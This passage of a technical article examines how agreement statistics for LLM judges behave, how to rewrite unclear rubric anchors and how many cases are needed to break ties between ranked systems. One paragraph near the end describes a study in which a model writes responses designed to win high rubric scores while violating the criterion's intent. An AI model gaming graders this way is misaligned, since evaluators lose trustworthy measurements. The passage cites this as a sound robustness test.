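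### Adding bad outputs raises kappa

An evaluator can therefore raise kappa by adding much worse outputs, even though the judges get no better at telling the original outputs apart. With 1,000 outputs and the shared variance of 0.1, kappa was 0.25. If the evaluator adds 100 outputs that are 2.9 points worse on average, with the same spread and the same errors, the difference between the two groups adds about 0.69 to the shared variance, and kappa rises to 0.73.

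The numbers in this example resemble those in ValueBlindBench, where the ordinary rationales averaged 4.35 and the 100 adversarial controls about 1.5. Half of the ordinary rationales had panel scores between 4.33 and 4.61, so including the controls would have widened the range considerably. Chang and colleagues do not say whether their kappas cover the 1,000 ordinary rationales or all 1,100.

Two details suggest that they left the controls out. First, they resampled market regimes to get the interval for the aggregate, and they describe only the ordinary cycles as belonging to regimes. Second, kappa for constraint awareness is low. If the judges had also given the controls very low scores on that dimension, including the controls would have pushed its kappa far above 0.20, even if the judges had disagreed completely about everything else. Neither detail is conclusive, since the judges might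 have given the controls higher scores on constraint awareness. If the controls are included, the 0.7168 is weak evidence of how well the panel distinguishes one competent rationale from another, which a ranking requires.

### A stricter judge

Kappa also falls when one judge is consistently harsher. Suppose judge 1 gives half the rationales a 5 and the other half a 4, and judge 2 always gives one point less. Each judge's scores have a variance of 0.25, the covariance is 0.25 and the means differ by 1, so kappa is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. If judge 2 gives two points less, kappa falls to 0.11, and the rules of ValueBlindBench would stop publication. In both cases, the judges agree completely about which rationales are better and would rank the systems in the same order.

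A difference in strictness between judges lowers alpha more, because alpha pools their scores. With many rationales, alpha in this example is 0 when the judges differ by one point and −0.6 when they differ by two. Rank correlation stays at 1 because it compares only the order in which the two judges rank the outputs. A low alpha with a high rank correlation therefore suggests that one judge is stricter than the other.

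The table compares this case with three others. In the last row, each judge scores a different quality without error, and the two qualities are only weakly related.

| Invented case | Variance of each judge's scores | Kappa | Alpha | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear anchor, varied outputs | 1.30 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Clear anchor, similar outputs | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Clear anchor, one judge a point stricter | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
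| Two readings of the anchor | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Correlation can show that one judge is stricter than another, but a low correlation doesn't show whether the outputs are similar or the judges interpret the dimension differently. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator has to look at the spread of each judge's scores. If each judge's scores vary widely but the judges disagree about which outputs are better, they probably interpret the dimension differently. If the judges give nearly everything a 4, the outputs may be too similar to separate. This is only a rough guide, because a vague anchor can also lead a judge to give everything a 4.

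Dalerci and colleagues made the comparison with three judges and 200 outputs per metric. For faithfulness, meaning whether an answer sticks to its source text, alpha was 0.51 and the average rank correlation was 0.55. For noise sensitivity, they were 0.42 and 0.43. They concluded that the judges ranked the outputs differently and did not just differ in how high they scored overall. Scores also varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge, so the disagreement was not random.

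They then read the outputs that divided the judges most. GPT-4o Mini marked an answer as unfaithful unless the causal link was explicit in the source, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted a reasonable inference. Comparing two coefficients could show that strictness wasn't the main problem, and so that the cases were worth reading, but it could not have revealed this difference.

Sometimes a single judge or a few outputs cause most of the disagreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai examiners graded the same 15 bar-exam answers. Kappa was 0.38 and 0.29 for the two pairs that included examiner A, but 0.75 for the other pair. Three of the answers concerned a point the regulations don't cover. Without those answers, alpha for the human panel was 0.73, close to the 0.79 of a panel of three language models. An evaluator who saw only the panel's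 average agreement might have rewritten the whole marking scheme, when it needed only a ruling on that point.

### When nearly every answer is the same

Many rubrics ask yes-or-no questions, and often almost every output deserves the same answer, which is an extreme form of range restriction. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, ratings of summary form matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11.

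Ratings that produce this result are easy to construct. Suppose two raters score 28 summaries. One gives the top score to all but four, and the other gives it to all but two, which are not among those four. They agree on 22 of the 28, or 78.6%. Chance alone would give 80.6%, so kappa is slightly negative. The raters may be sensible and have seen almost no bad summaries.

Norman and colleagues describe a more extreme case in RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which people preferred one answer. RewardBench normally lists the preferred answer first, so the correct label is "A" for every item and kappa is exactly zero for any judge, however accurate. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the positions, kappa for their 21 judges ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

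Some researchers avoid kappa for this reason. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, report a statistic called PABAK, which for two labels is twice the raw agreement minus 1. Their annotators agreed on 92% of one set of pairs, giving a PABAK of 0.84. PABAK avoids the strange negative values, but two annotators who ticked "equivalent" every time without reading would score a perfect 1. A high PABAK therefore shows that raters rarely contradicted each other, but not that they can recognize the rare bad case.

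### Six judges on six safety criteria

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. Six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about GPT-4o Mini's responses to two sets of queries. The first set had 300 queries asking for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as hiring. The second had 56 queries about violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. The researchers translated everything from English into five other languages. The results below are for English, with raw agreement averaged over pairs of judges.

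| Criterion | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

On helpfulness, the judges agreed about 90% of the time in both categories, but alpha was 0.19 for advice and 0.78 for violence. Sorting the advice criteria by raw agreement puts refusal first and explanation fifth, while sorting by alpha puts explanation first. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that raw agreement can greatly overstate how consistent judges are, and recommend reporting it alongside a chance-corrected measure.

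A low alpha here has several causes. GPT-4o Mini almost never refused to give advice, so the alpha of 0.40 for refusal depends on very few cases. With about 300 responses and 15 pairs of judges, 99.8% agreement leaves roughly ten conflicting pairs of verdicts, which could come from one or two responses. Alpha was 0.60 for the Arabic translations and 0.05 for the Telugu ones, although raw agreement was above 99% in both. These figures don't show that the judges understand "refusal" in Arabic but not in Telugu.

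On the safety dimension, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. Suppose it had rated every response unsafe and the other five judges had rated every response safe. Of the 15 pairs of judges, ten would always agree and five never would, giving a raw agreement of 67% and an alpha of −0.2. The actual figures are close to these. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings come from a different idea of what "safe" means, though in the formula they look like those of a strict judge, so the evaluator still has to decide whether the criterion covers giving the advice at all.

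The cultural sensitivity scores in the violence category are the clearest sign of a vague criterion. Raw agreement of 54% with an alpha near zero implies that the verdicts split roughly 60/40, so a dominant label can't explain the low alpha. When the researchers read one judge's explanations in English and Hindi for the advice queries, they found that it sometimes treated the criterion as the presence of cultural cues and sometimes as the absence of stereotypes. They checked only a subset of that judge's verdicts, so their check doesn't show how much of the disagreement these two readings cause.

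### Twenty-one judges against human labels

Norman and colleagues measured the gap between raw and corrected agreement on a larger scale, comparing 21 judges with human labels, not with each other, on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where a judge chooses between two replies or declares a tie, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below its raw agreement. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human labels 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers, and about 10 on RewardBench.

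The direction of this result is sound, but the size of the MT-Bench gap is misleading. Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance agreement of about one third among three balanced labels. At that rate of chance agreement, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, not 0.51. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. Their raw figure excludes every item that people had labelled a tie, and nothing suggests that their kappa does too. The comparison therefore mixes the correction for chance with the difficulty of recognizing ties, so an evaluator can't simply subtract 39 points from another study's raw figure.

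The study also shows that a judge's kappa on one task doesn't carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.47 on MT-Bench, 0.28 on JudgeBench and 0.77 on RewardBench. It would have passed a threshold of 0.4 on MT-Bench and RewardBench but failed on JudgeBench.

### What could lie behind the 0.20

A narrow range of scores could explain much of the low agreement on constraint awareness. In a sample of 120 rationales, GPT-5.5's scores on this dimension had a standard deviation of 0.60 (a variance of 0.36) under the original anchor. If the other judges had the same spread and average, a kappa of 0.20 would mean a shared variance of about 0.07 and an error variance of about 0.29. These are close to the figures for a clear anchor applied to similar outputs. The anchor may still contribute to the low agreement, since the error variance could come from careless slips, different readings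 of the anchor, or both.

Random variation between runs is harder to rule out for this dimension than for the aggregate score. Claude's three scores for each rationale were nearly identical, and their stability of 0.9874 exceeded the required 0.90, but Chang and colleagues calculated that figure from aggregate scores. Stability can vary a lot with the task and the quality being scored. When Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judge models three times each with identical prompts, the models' agreement with themselves on MT-Bench ranged from 0.27 to 0.56.

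Averaging kappa over three pairs of judges could also hide one unusual judge. An average of 0.2 can come from kappas of 0.6, 0 and 0, where two judges agree fairly well and the third agrees with neither beyond chance, or from three kappas of 0.2, where every pair agrees only slightly. Chang and colleagues publish neither the three separate kappas nor each judge's average score on constraint awareness. Those six numbers would fit on two lines. With them, the spread of each judge's scores and a rank correlation, readers could tell whether to look first at the anchor, at one judge or at the choice of outputs. They still could not tell which judge's reading is right. Han and Kim found that clearer rubrics can increase judges' agreement with each other without increasing their agreement with people.

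## Rewriting an unclear anchor and testing the result

Low agreement on a dimension doesn't show which words in its anchor cause the disagreement. An anchor usually contains several requirements, and judges may interpret all but one of them the same way. Rewriting the whole anchor may spoil the parts that work, so it is better to find the contested part, change only that, and score new cases to see whether the change helped.

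### Finding the contested clause

In October 2026, Han and Kim tested a procedure for rewriting unclear anchors. An editor model splits each dimension into clauses that an output can pass or fail separately. Each judge then gives a verdict on every clause for a set of development cases, with a sentence or two of reasons. The evaluator counts how often pairs of judges disagree on each clause. Five judges make ten pairs, so if three pass an output on a clause and two fail it, six of the ten pairs disagree.

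This count mixes two problems. Judges may interpret the clause differently, or each judge's scores may change from one run to the next. Han and Kim looked at repeat runs only at the end, to describe the disagreement that remained. Checking repeat runs before any rewriting is more useful, because new wording may do little for a judge that keeps making arithmetic errors. In this invented example, two judges each score the same trading rationales twice.

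| Clause | The two judges differ | A judge differs from itself, on average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the portfolio's limits | 6% | 5% | 1 point |
| Keeps the trade within the limits | 24% | 22% | 2 points |
| Lets the limits shape the size of the trade | 38% | 8% | 30 points |

Suppose one judge passes a given output with probability p and another passes it with probability q, and that separate runs are independent. The two judges disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the first judge disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of those two probabilities from the disagreement between judges leaves (p − q)². This is zero when both judges are equally likely to pass the output, however much their verdicts vary from run to run, and it grows as the gap between p and q widens.

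Here, each judge gives conflicting answers about whether the trade stays within the limits nearly as often as different judges disagree about it. The wording of that clause is probably fine, and a program should do the arithmetic. Only the clause about the size of the trade needs rewriting.

The comparison is less useful for a judge whose scores hardly vary. In Han and Kim's repeat runs on news summaries, GPT-6 Luna changed its score in 25% of comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in only 2%, but it ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model pick its most likely answer almost every time. A judge this consistent can make the same mistake on every run, which then looks like a different reading of the clause. The judge's stated reasons are the best way to tell which it is.

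The unclear part of an anchor is likely to be a clause that requires interpretation. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges applied 931 yes-or-no criteria to reports by AI research systems. They disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts where the criterion required critical analysis, and on 14% to 15% where it required a list or depth.

Once the evaluator has found the contested clauses, the editor model rewrites each one, using the outputs the judges disagreed on and the reasons they gave. Han and Kim rewrote at most half the clauses in a dimension, and never more than five. Where they could, they attached an output that every judge had passed and one that every judge had failed. In the trading example, the new clause might read "States which limit the trade comes closest to, and how that affected its size".

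The judges then score cases that the editor did not use to rewrite the anchor. Han and Kim reserved 80% of their data for this test and kept all summaries of the same article on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the editor could have fitted the new wording to articles that reappeared in the test.

### The rewritten anchor in ValueBlindBench

Chang and colleagues rewrote the anchors for constraint awareness to require explicit arithmetic and left the other five dimensions unchanged. GPT-5.5 then rescored 120 rationales. The average score it gave on this dimension fell by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.33 to 0.51), and the standard deviation rose from 0.60 to 0.81. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored highest under the old anchors, but under the new ones Qwen3-235B came first, followed by Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

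Chang and colleagues conclude that the old wording had partly rewarded systems for talking about constraints. The test supports at least the claim that wording matters, since the judge and the rationales stayed the same and random variation would be unlikely to lower the average that far. The new ranking is less certain, because the article omits the four averages behind it and the only judge was one of the ranked systems.

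The test used only one judge, so it can't show whether the rewrite fixed the original fault, which was that three judges disagreed. The variance of GPT-5.5's scores rose from 0.36 to 0.66. This looks encouraging, because similar scores depress kappa, but kappa could still rise or fall. Suppose the other judges' scores spread out by the same amount. The starting kappa of 0.20 implies that the judges shared a variance of about 0.07. If they shared all the added variance, kappa would rise to about 0.56 and the dimension would qualify for a headline. If they shared none of it, kappa would fall to about 0.11 and the study's rules would not allow any ranking on constraint awareness.

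Chang and colleagues also cite DeepSeek V4 Pro, a judge from outside the panel, which scored Qwen above Gemini on constraint awareness. But DeepSeek used the old anchor, so its scores are not evidence about the new one. If anything, they are evidence that changing the judge might produce part of the new order even with the old wording.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement under the new anchor remains an open question. They could have tested it by having Claude and Gemini rescore the same 120 rationales. This would have taken 240 calls, or 480 with Claude's usual three runs, a small addition to the 5,500 calls the study made.

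### More agreement between judges, but not with people

Han and Kim ran the missing kind of test, comparing scores from five judges with human scores. The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The cases and human scores came from three public datasets: SummEval (400 news summaries, scored on four qualities by three experts), HealthBench (1,000 items from 890 medical conversations, judged pass or fail by physicians) and USR Topical-Chat (360 chat replies, scored on six qualities by three annotators).

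Every judge scored the held-out cases under six versions of the rubric:

- the original guideline
- a published judging prompt, such as HealthBench's official one
- a one-shot rewrite, in which the editor model revised the rubric without knowing where judges disagreed
- the original guideline split into clauses
- the split guideline with the contested clauses rewritten
- the split guideline with an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random, rewritten in the same way

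Rewriting the contested clauses could raise agreement only because any editing with a few examples would. The random-clause version is the control, and comparing the two edited versions tests this possibility.

Han and Kim fixed their main comparisons in advance and decided to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. They measured agreement with people by rank correlation on SummEval and USR, and by macro F1 on HealthBench. Macro F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms and gives each possible verdict equal weight. The table shows the effect of rewriting the contested clauses, with 95% intervals.

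| Dataset | Alpha, compared with the original | Alpha, compared with the random-clause control | Agreement with people, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

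On SummEval, rewriting the contested clauses raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting random clauses left it at 0.572, so choosing which clauses to rewrite clearly mattered. But the judges' scores did not come measurably closer to the experts'. Han and Kim warn that this doesn't prove there was no change, though given the interval, the correlation of about 0.50 is unlikely to have risen by much more than 0.02.

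Neither of the other datasets met the criterion for alpha. On HealthBench, the edits changed only 5 of 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the held-out cases, and none of the five came with examples. Agreement with physicians fell slightly, but not significantly after correction for nine comparisons. On USR, alpha rose by less than the required 0.05.

On all three datasets, judges matched people slightly better after the random edits than after the edits to contested clauses. The gaps were 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012, and every interval included zero (just barely on SummEval), so this is only weak evidence against repairing rubrics by agreement alone.

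The panel was also weighted toward one model family, with three Claude models among the judges. The editor was a Claude model too, so it may have written clauses that other Claude models were especially likely to interpret the same way. The editor rewrote each clause only once, so the study doesn't rule out better results from several rounds.

### How a rewrite can settle on the wrong reading

The judges' agreement with each other can differ from the panel's agreement with human raters. In the trading rationales example, three judges might reward discussing limits and two might reward showing the sums. This calculation assumes that the two qualities are unrelated and vary equally, and that each judge scores the quality it rewards without error. In three of the ten pairs of judges, both reward discussing limits, and in one pair, both reward showing the sums, so the average correlation between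 judges is 0.4. The other columns give the correlation between the panel's average score and the scores of three possible groups of human raters.

| Anchor | Judges with each other | With people who credit discussion | With people who credit sums | With people split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Rewritten to require discussion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
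| Rewritten to require sums | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Both rewrites produce perfect agreement between judges, but the judges' scores don't show which one matches the people's reading. An editor model that sees only the judges' reasons may well write the majority of judges' reading into the anchor. If the people hold the other reading, the rewrite removes whatever agreement the judges had with them.

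When the human raters are also split between two readings of an anchor, rewriting it to specify either one lowers the judges' agreement with the human scores, because the judges' average under the unclear anchor had mixed the two readings much as the human average did. This may matter for SummEval and USR, where the human score is the average of three people's ratings. It would still be a poor reason to keep an unclear anchor, since an evaluator who wants both qualities should score them separately.

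*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that judges share readings that people don't hold. It compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Ratings of whether the language was acceptable had an average correlation of 0.36 between two judges and between two people, but only 0.21 between a judge and a person. Detecting hallucinations gave a similar pattern. On task quality, which raters could check against stated requirements, judges and people correlated at 0.42, close to the 0.47 between people.

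That last result favors operational anchors, since judges and people have less room to disagree when both check the same observable thing. But it comes from one quality that was checkable from the start, so it doesn't show that rewriting the anchor for a vague quality would produce similar agreement.

Adding judges helped up to a point. On acceptable language, a single judge's correlation with the average of two raters was about 0.25, and the average of five judges reached about 0.38 (converted from the angles that Mukherjee and colleagues report). By extrapolation, no number of such judges would get past about 0.40, while a single person reached 0.43. The gap is small, but a large panel should beat one person comfortably because averaging removes random error. The judges therefore probably share some misreading, which averaging can't remove.

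### Which edits bring judges closer to people

Other researchers have edited the judge's rubric and compared the new scores with existing human ones. This measures whether an edit helps the judge interpret the rubric as the human raters did. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) did this for student essays and for how well AI responses followed instructions in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. Their judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both now old models.

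Across the essays, GPT-4o usually scored better when given context and example essays, while Llama's results varied. For word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.44 when it scored all the essay qualities in one call and 0.45 when it scored each quality in a separate call. Adding context and three example essays to the separate calls raised the correlation to 0.55. For Llama, the same three versions gave 0.53, 0.55 and 0.51, so the additions lowered the correlation.

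Separate calls made a much bigger difference to the scoring of instructions. GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.17 when it answered all the yes-or-no questions about a response together, and 0.46 when it answered them one at a time. Judges given the whole list leaned heavily towards "yes". But splitting a quality into parts didn't always help. GPT-4o's single overall scores matched people's overall scores better, at 0.54. Huynh and colleagues suggest that counting "yes" answers weights every question equally, which people don't do when they give an overall score.

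Adding text to a criterion can lower a judge's agreement with people. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three judges with nine human annotators on reports by AI research systems. In pass-or-fail grading, short examples written by experts raised macro F1 by 1 to 3 points. When a language model expanded the criteria with qualifiers and examples, macro F1 fell by 19 to 22 points, probably because the expansion added demands that the human annotators had not applied. Han and Kim's one-shot rewrite, whose instructions forbade new demands, changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every dataset.

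Sharma and colleagues also found that judges matched people better on pass-or-fail grading than on a scale with a middle option for partial credit. Macro F1 averaged 0.73 with two options and 0.55 with three. Part of that gap arises because random guessing scores lower when there are more options. A judge guessing at random among equally common verdicts would score 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three. Removing partial credit removes one source of disagreement, but these figures exaggerate the benefit.

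### Dropping criteria or locking the rubric

An evaluator can also discard criteria on which judges disagree too often. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores each criterion by adding 1 to the number of outputs on which all judges agree and dividing by the total number of outputs plus 2. It keeps criteria that score at least 0.80. With 10 outputs, a criterion passes if all judges agree on 9 of them (0.83) but fails if they agree on only 8 (0.75). On a legal benchmark, this filter raised the judges' kappa with human labels from 0.60 to 0.74.

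So filtering by agreement alone can improve the match with people, which Han and Kim's rewriting did not. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because Han and Kim's judges still had to score the difficult qualities, while a filter removes difficult criteria from the comparison. On one set of financial tasks, it kept only 286 of 624 criteria. It was also a poor guide to individual criteria on the legal benchmark, where a criterion's score correlated at only 0.13 with its agreement with people. A filter like this can easily remove the criteria that require judgment and leave those that are easy to check, and it needs at least three judges.

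Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, keep the whole rubric but restrict how the judge applies it. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist once, and the judge uses that checklist for every output. The judge has to cite evidence for its decisions, and a program checks that any quoted evidence appears in the text. The researchers then adjust the scores to match 200 human-scored examples. With GPT-4o mini as the judge of student essays, kappa with human scores rose from 0.46 to 0.71. The same adjustment applied to ordinary judge scores reached only 0.54, so the human examples don't explain the whole gain.

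Hong and colleagues found that removing any one of the three steps lowered kappa on all four datasets they tried, though on the essays each drop was smaller than its standard error. They admit that a vague rubric can stay vague once locked, which is the method's main weakness here. A program can confirm that a rationale contains the words "a healthy cash reserve", but it can't confirm that those words deserve a 5.

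### When to rewrite, split, drop or ask people

Rewriting suits a clause when judges disagree with each other about it much more than each judge disagrees with itself on repeated scorings, and when someone with authority over the rubric, such as the portfolio's owner, knows what the clause should mean. Once that person has decided on the meaning, an editor model may draft the wording.

When a rubric is meant to reproduce the judgment of doctors, teachers or customers, sometimes nobody knows which reading is right until the evaluator asks them. A small number of answers can be enough. The evaluator can pick 20 outputs that pass under one reading and fail under the other, and show each to a different member of that group without mentioning either reading. If people favored neither reading, 15 or more of the 20 verdicts would agree with the same reading only about 4% of the time, so a result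 that lopsided is a good reason to adopt the favored reading.

If judges divide evenly over a clause, that suggests it contains two qualities, and the evaluator should split it. The split needs testing, because dividing SummEval's guideline into clauses slightly lowered alpha, from 0.577 to 0.556. If judges mostly contradict themselves, using a program for the part that can be calculated is likely to help more than rewording the clause.

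Dropping a clause makes sense when it adds little to the dimension or when nobody can say what evidence would satisfy it. Dropping a central clause changes what the dimension measures, so the dimension's name should change too. A "constraint awareness" score that no longer covers the size of trades would mislead readers more than a low kappa would.

Whichever repair the evaluator chooses, scores under the new anchor should change when the quality being measured changes, and for little other reason. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of edits that left the correct answer unchanged, such as rewording, but changed it after only 31.9% of small edits that changed the correct answer. To test the trading anchor, the evaluator could reorder a rationale's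 sentences, which shouldn't affect the score, and then change one figure so that the trade breaks the cash limit, which should affect it.

Trying to cheat the new anchor is another useful test. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) used one model to write responses designed to earn a high score while violating a criterion's intent, and another to check whether they did. Repairs that included replacing abstract wording with observable evidence cut the attacks' success rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha changed little, from 0.531 to 0.519. An evaluator who measured only agreement would have seen no improvement and might have discarded the better rubric.

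## How ties arise, and how many cases would break them

Even when every judge reads an anchor the same way, two systems can finish level or nearly level. The scale may have too few steps to show a difference, or most outputs may score near the top of it. The true gap may be smaller than the random variation in the scores, or too small for anyone to care about. Adding cases helps with only some of these problems. (Weights can also create a tie when an evaluator combines dimensions.)

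### Coarse scales and generous judges

A judge limited to whole-number scores from 1 to 5 has to give the same score to many outputs that differ in quality. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how often this happens. They had 12 judge models rate pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, one response at a time, and compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences. The table gives the results for two of the judges.

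| Judge and scale | Preferred response scored higher | Tie | Preferred response scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale helped Llama, whose correct orderings rose by 11.1 points and wrong ones by 4.3. InternLM's correct orderings rose by 17.4 points and its wrong ones by 17.8, about what breaking the ties at random would have produced. These are old models, but the pattern makes sense because a finer scale only helps a judge that can tell the outputs apart.

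Finer scales also make judges agree less often. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memories, tried several scales on 30 samples. Its three judges all gave the same score 40% of the time on a five-point scale and 13% of the time on a ten-point scale. Much of that drop occurs simply because judges have more scores to choose from. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges' scores matched human scores best on a 0–5 scale.

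Girrbach and colleagues suggest keeping the scale and averaging its scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If a judge gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the output gets 4.4. This method matched or beat ordinary ten-point ratings at picking the better response, with average gains of up to 5 percentage points. However, it requires access to the model's probabilities, and it failed with one judge that didn't follow the prompt.

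Ties on single outputs do less harm to a ranking than scores bunched near the top, because averages over hundreds of cases can still differ. Two of the stronger judges in the same study gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. In ValueBlindBench, the median score for an ordinary rationale was 4.50 out of 5, which left a better system little room to score higher. More cases of the same kind would not fix this, but harder cases would help, as would an anchor that reserves the top score for something rarer.

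A tie near the ceiling may also mean that the systems have mastered the task. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically alike and close to the ceiling, and stagnated if they are alike but not close to the ceiling. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. That count depends heavily on their formula's use of the square root of the number of questions, which treats a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100. When they used the full number, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

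### Ties that the judge's instructions create

Instructions meant to remove a bias can also produce ties. Zhao and colleagues studied judges that choose between two answers or declare a tie. The judges gave too much weight to citations. On one set of pairs with the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time. The researchers then told the judges, in increasingly strict terms, to ignore citations. They wanted this to produce more ties on these pairs.

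They also tested 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations left out a reasoning step. Both human annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. Under the second-strictest instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and declared a tie the rest of the time. Under the strictest, GPT-5.5 chose it only 2% of the time, although those instructions practically required ties. The judges still chose right answers over wrong ones at least 93% of the time, so a simple accuracy check would have missed the problem.

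Zhao and colleagues distinguish ties between equivalent answers, ties where people are also unsure, and ties where people can see a difference that the judge's scores don't show. A judge's overall tie rate combines all three, so an evaluator who tightens a judge's instructions should test them on some pairs of answers where people have confirmed a modest difference.

### Crowding

Gaps between neighboring systems shrink as more systems share a score range. Four systems spread over 0.3 points are 0.1 apart on average, and ten are 0.033 apart. The number of cases needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so separating neighbors among the ten takes about nine times as many cases as among the four.

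The smallest gap shrinks even faster as systems are added. If the scores between the first and last are random, the expected smallest gap is the range divided by the square of the number of gaps, which is 0.033 points for four systems and 0.004 for ten. A long leaderboard will nearly always contain some near-ties, however carefully the evaluator scored it.

More systems also mean more comparisons, and so more chances of a false finding. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, ranked 37 models, which makes 666 pairs. With 100 cases, correcting for that many comparisons raised the minimum detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Detecting a gap of 0.28 after the correction would take about three times as many cases.

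Real systems get similar scores when an evaluator compares only the best ones. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four test sets.

### What 250 cases could detect

In ValueBlindBench, Gemini finished between GPT-5.5 and Qwen, 0.009 points from GPT-5.5 and 0.018 from Qwen, which put the outer two 0.027 apart. Each system had completed 250 ordinary decision cycles. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of cases a comparison needs. With one answer per case, it becomes:

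cases = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ gap²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a gap where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. SD is the standard deviation of the difference between two systems' scores on the same case. Scoring both systems on the same cases removes variation they share, such as the effect of a market that is hard for both.

Chang and colleagues assumed an SD of 1 when they planned the study. The last column of the table uses 0.4, for reasons given below.

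| Gap | Cases per system, SD 1 | Cases per system, SD 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.027 (GPT-5.5 and Qwen) | 10,770 | 1,720 |
| 0.018 (Gemini and Qwen) | 24,200 | 3,880 |
| 0.009 (GPT-5.5 and Gemini) | 96,900 | 15,500 |

The formula can be rearranged to give the minimum detectable effect, which is 0.18 points for 250 cases and an SD of 1. Chang and colleagues give 0.29. Their correction for 36 comparisons probably explains most of the difference, since it could raise the figure to about 0.26. The corrected figure would be 0.29 with 200 cycles per system instead of 250. By any of these figures, the three gaps are far too small for the study to detect reliably.

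*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that a study can still detect a gap smaller than its minimum detectable effect. The chance of detecting it is lower, though, and falls to one half when the gap is about 70% of the minimum. With 250 cases and an SD of 1, a true gap of 0.009 would produce a significant result about 5% of the time, barely more often than if there were no gap. About a third of those significant results would favor the wrong system.

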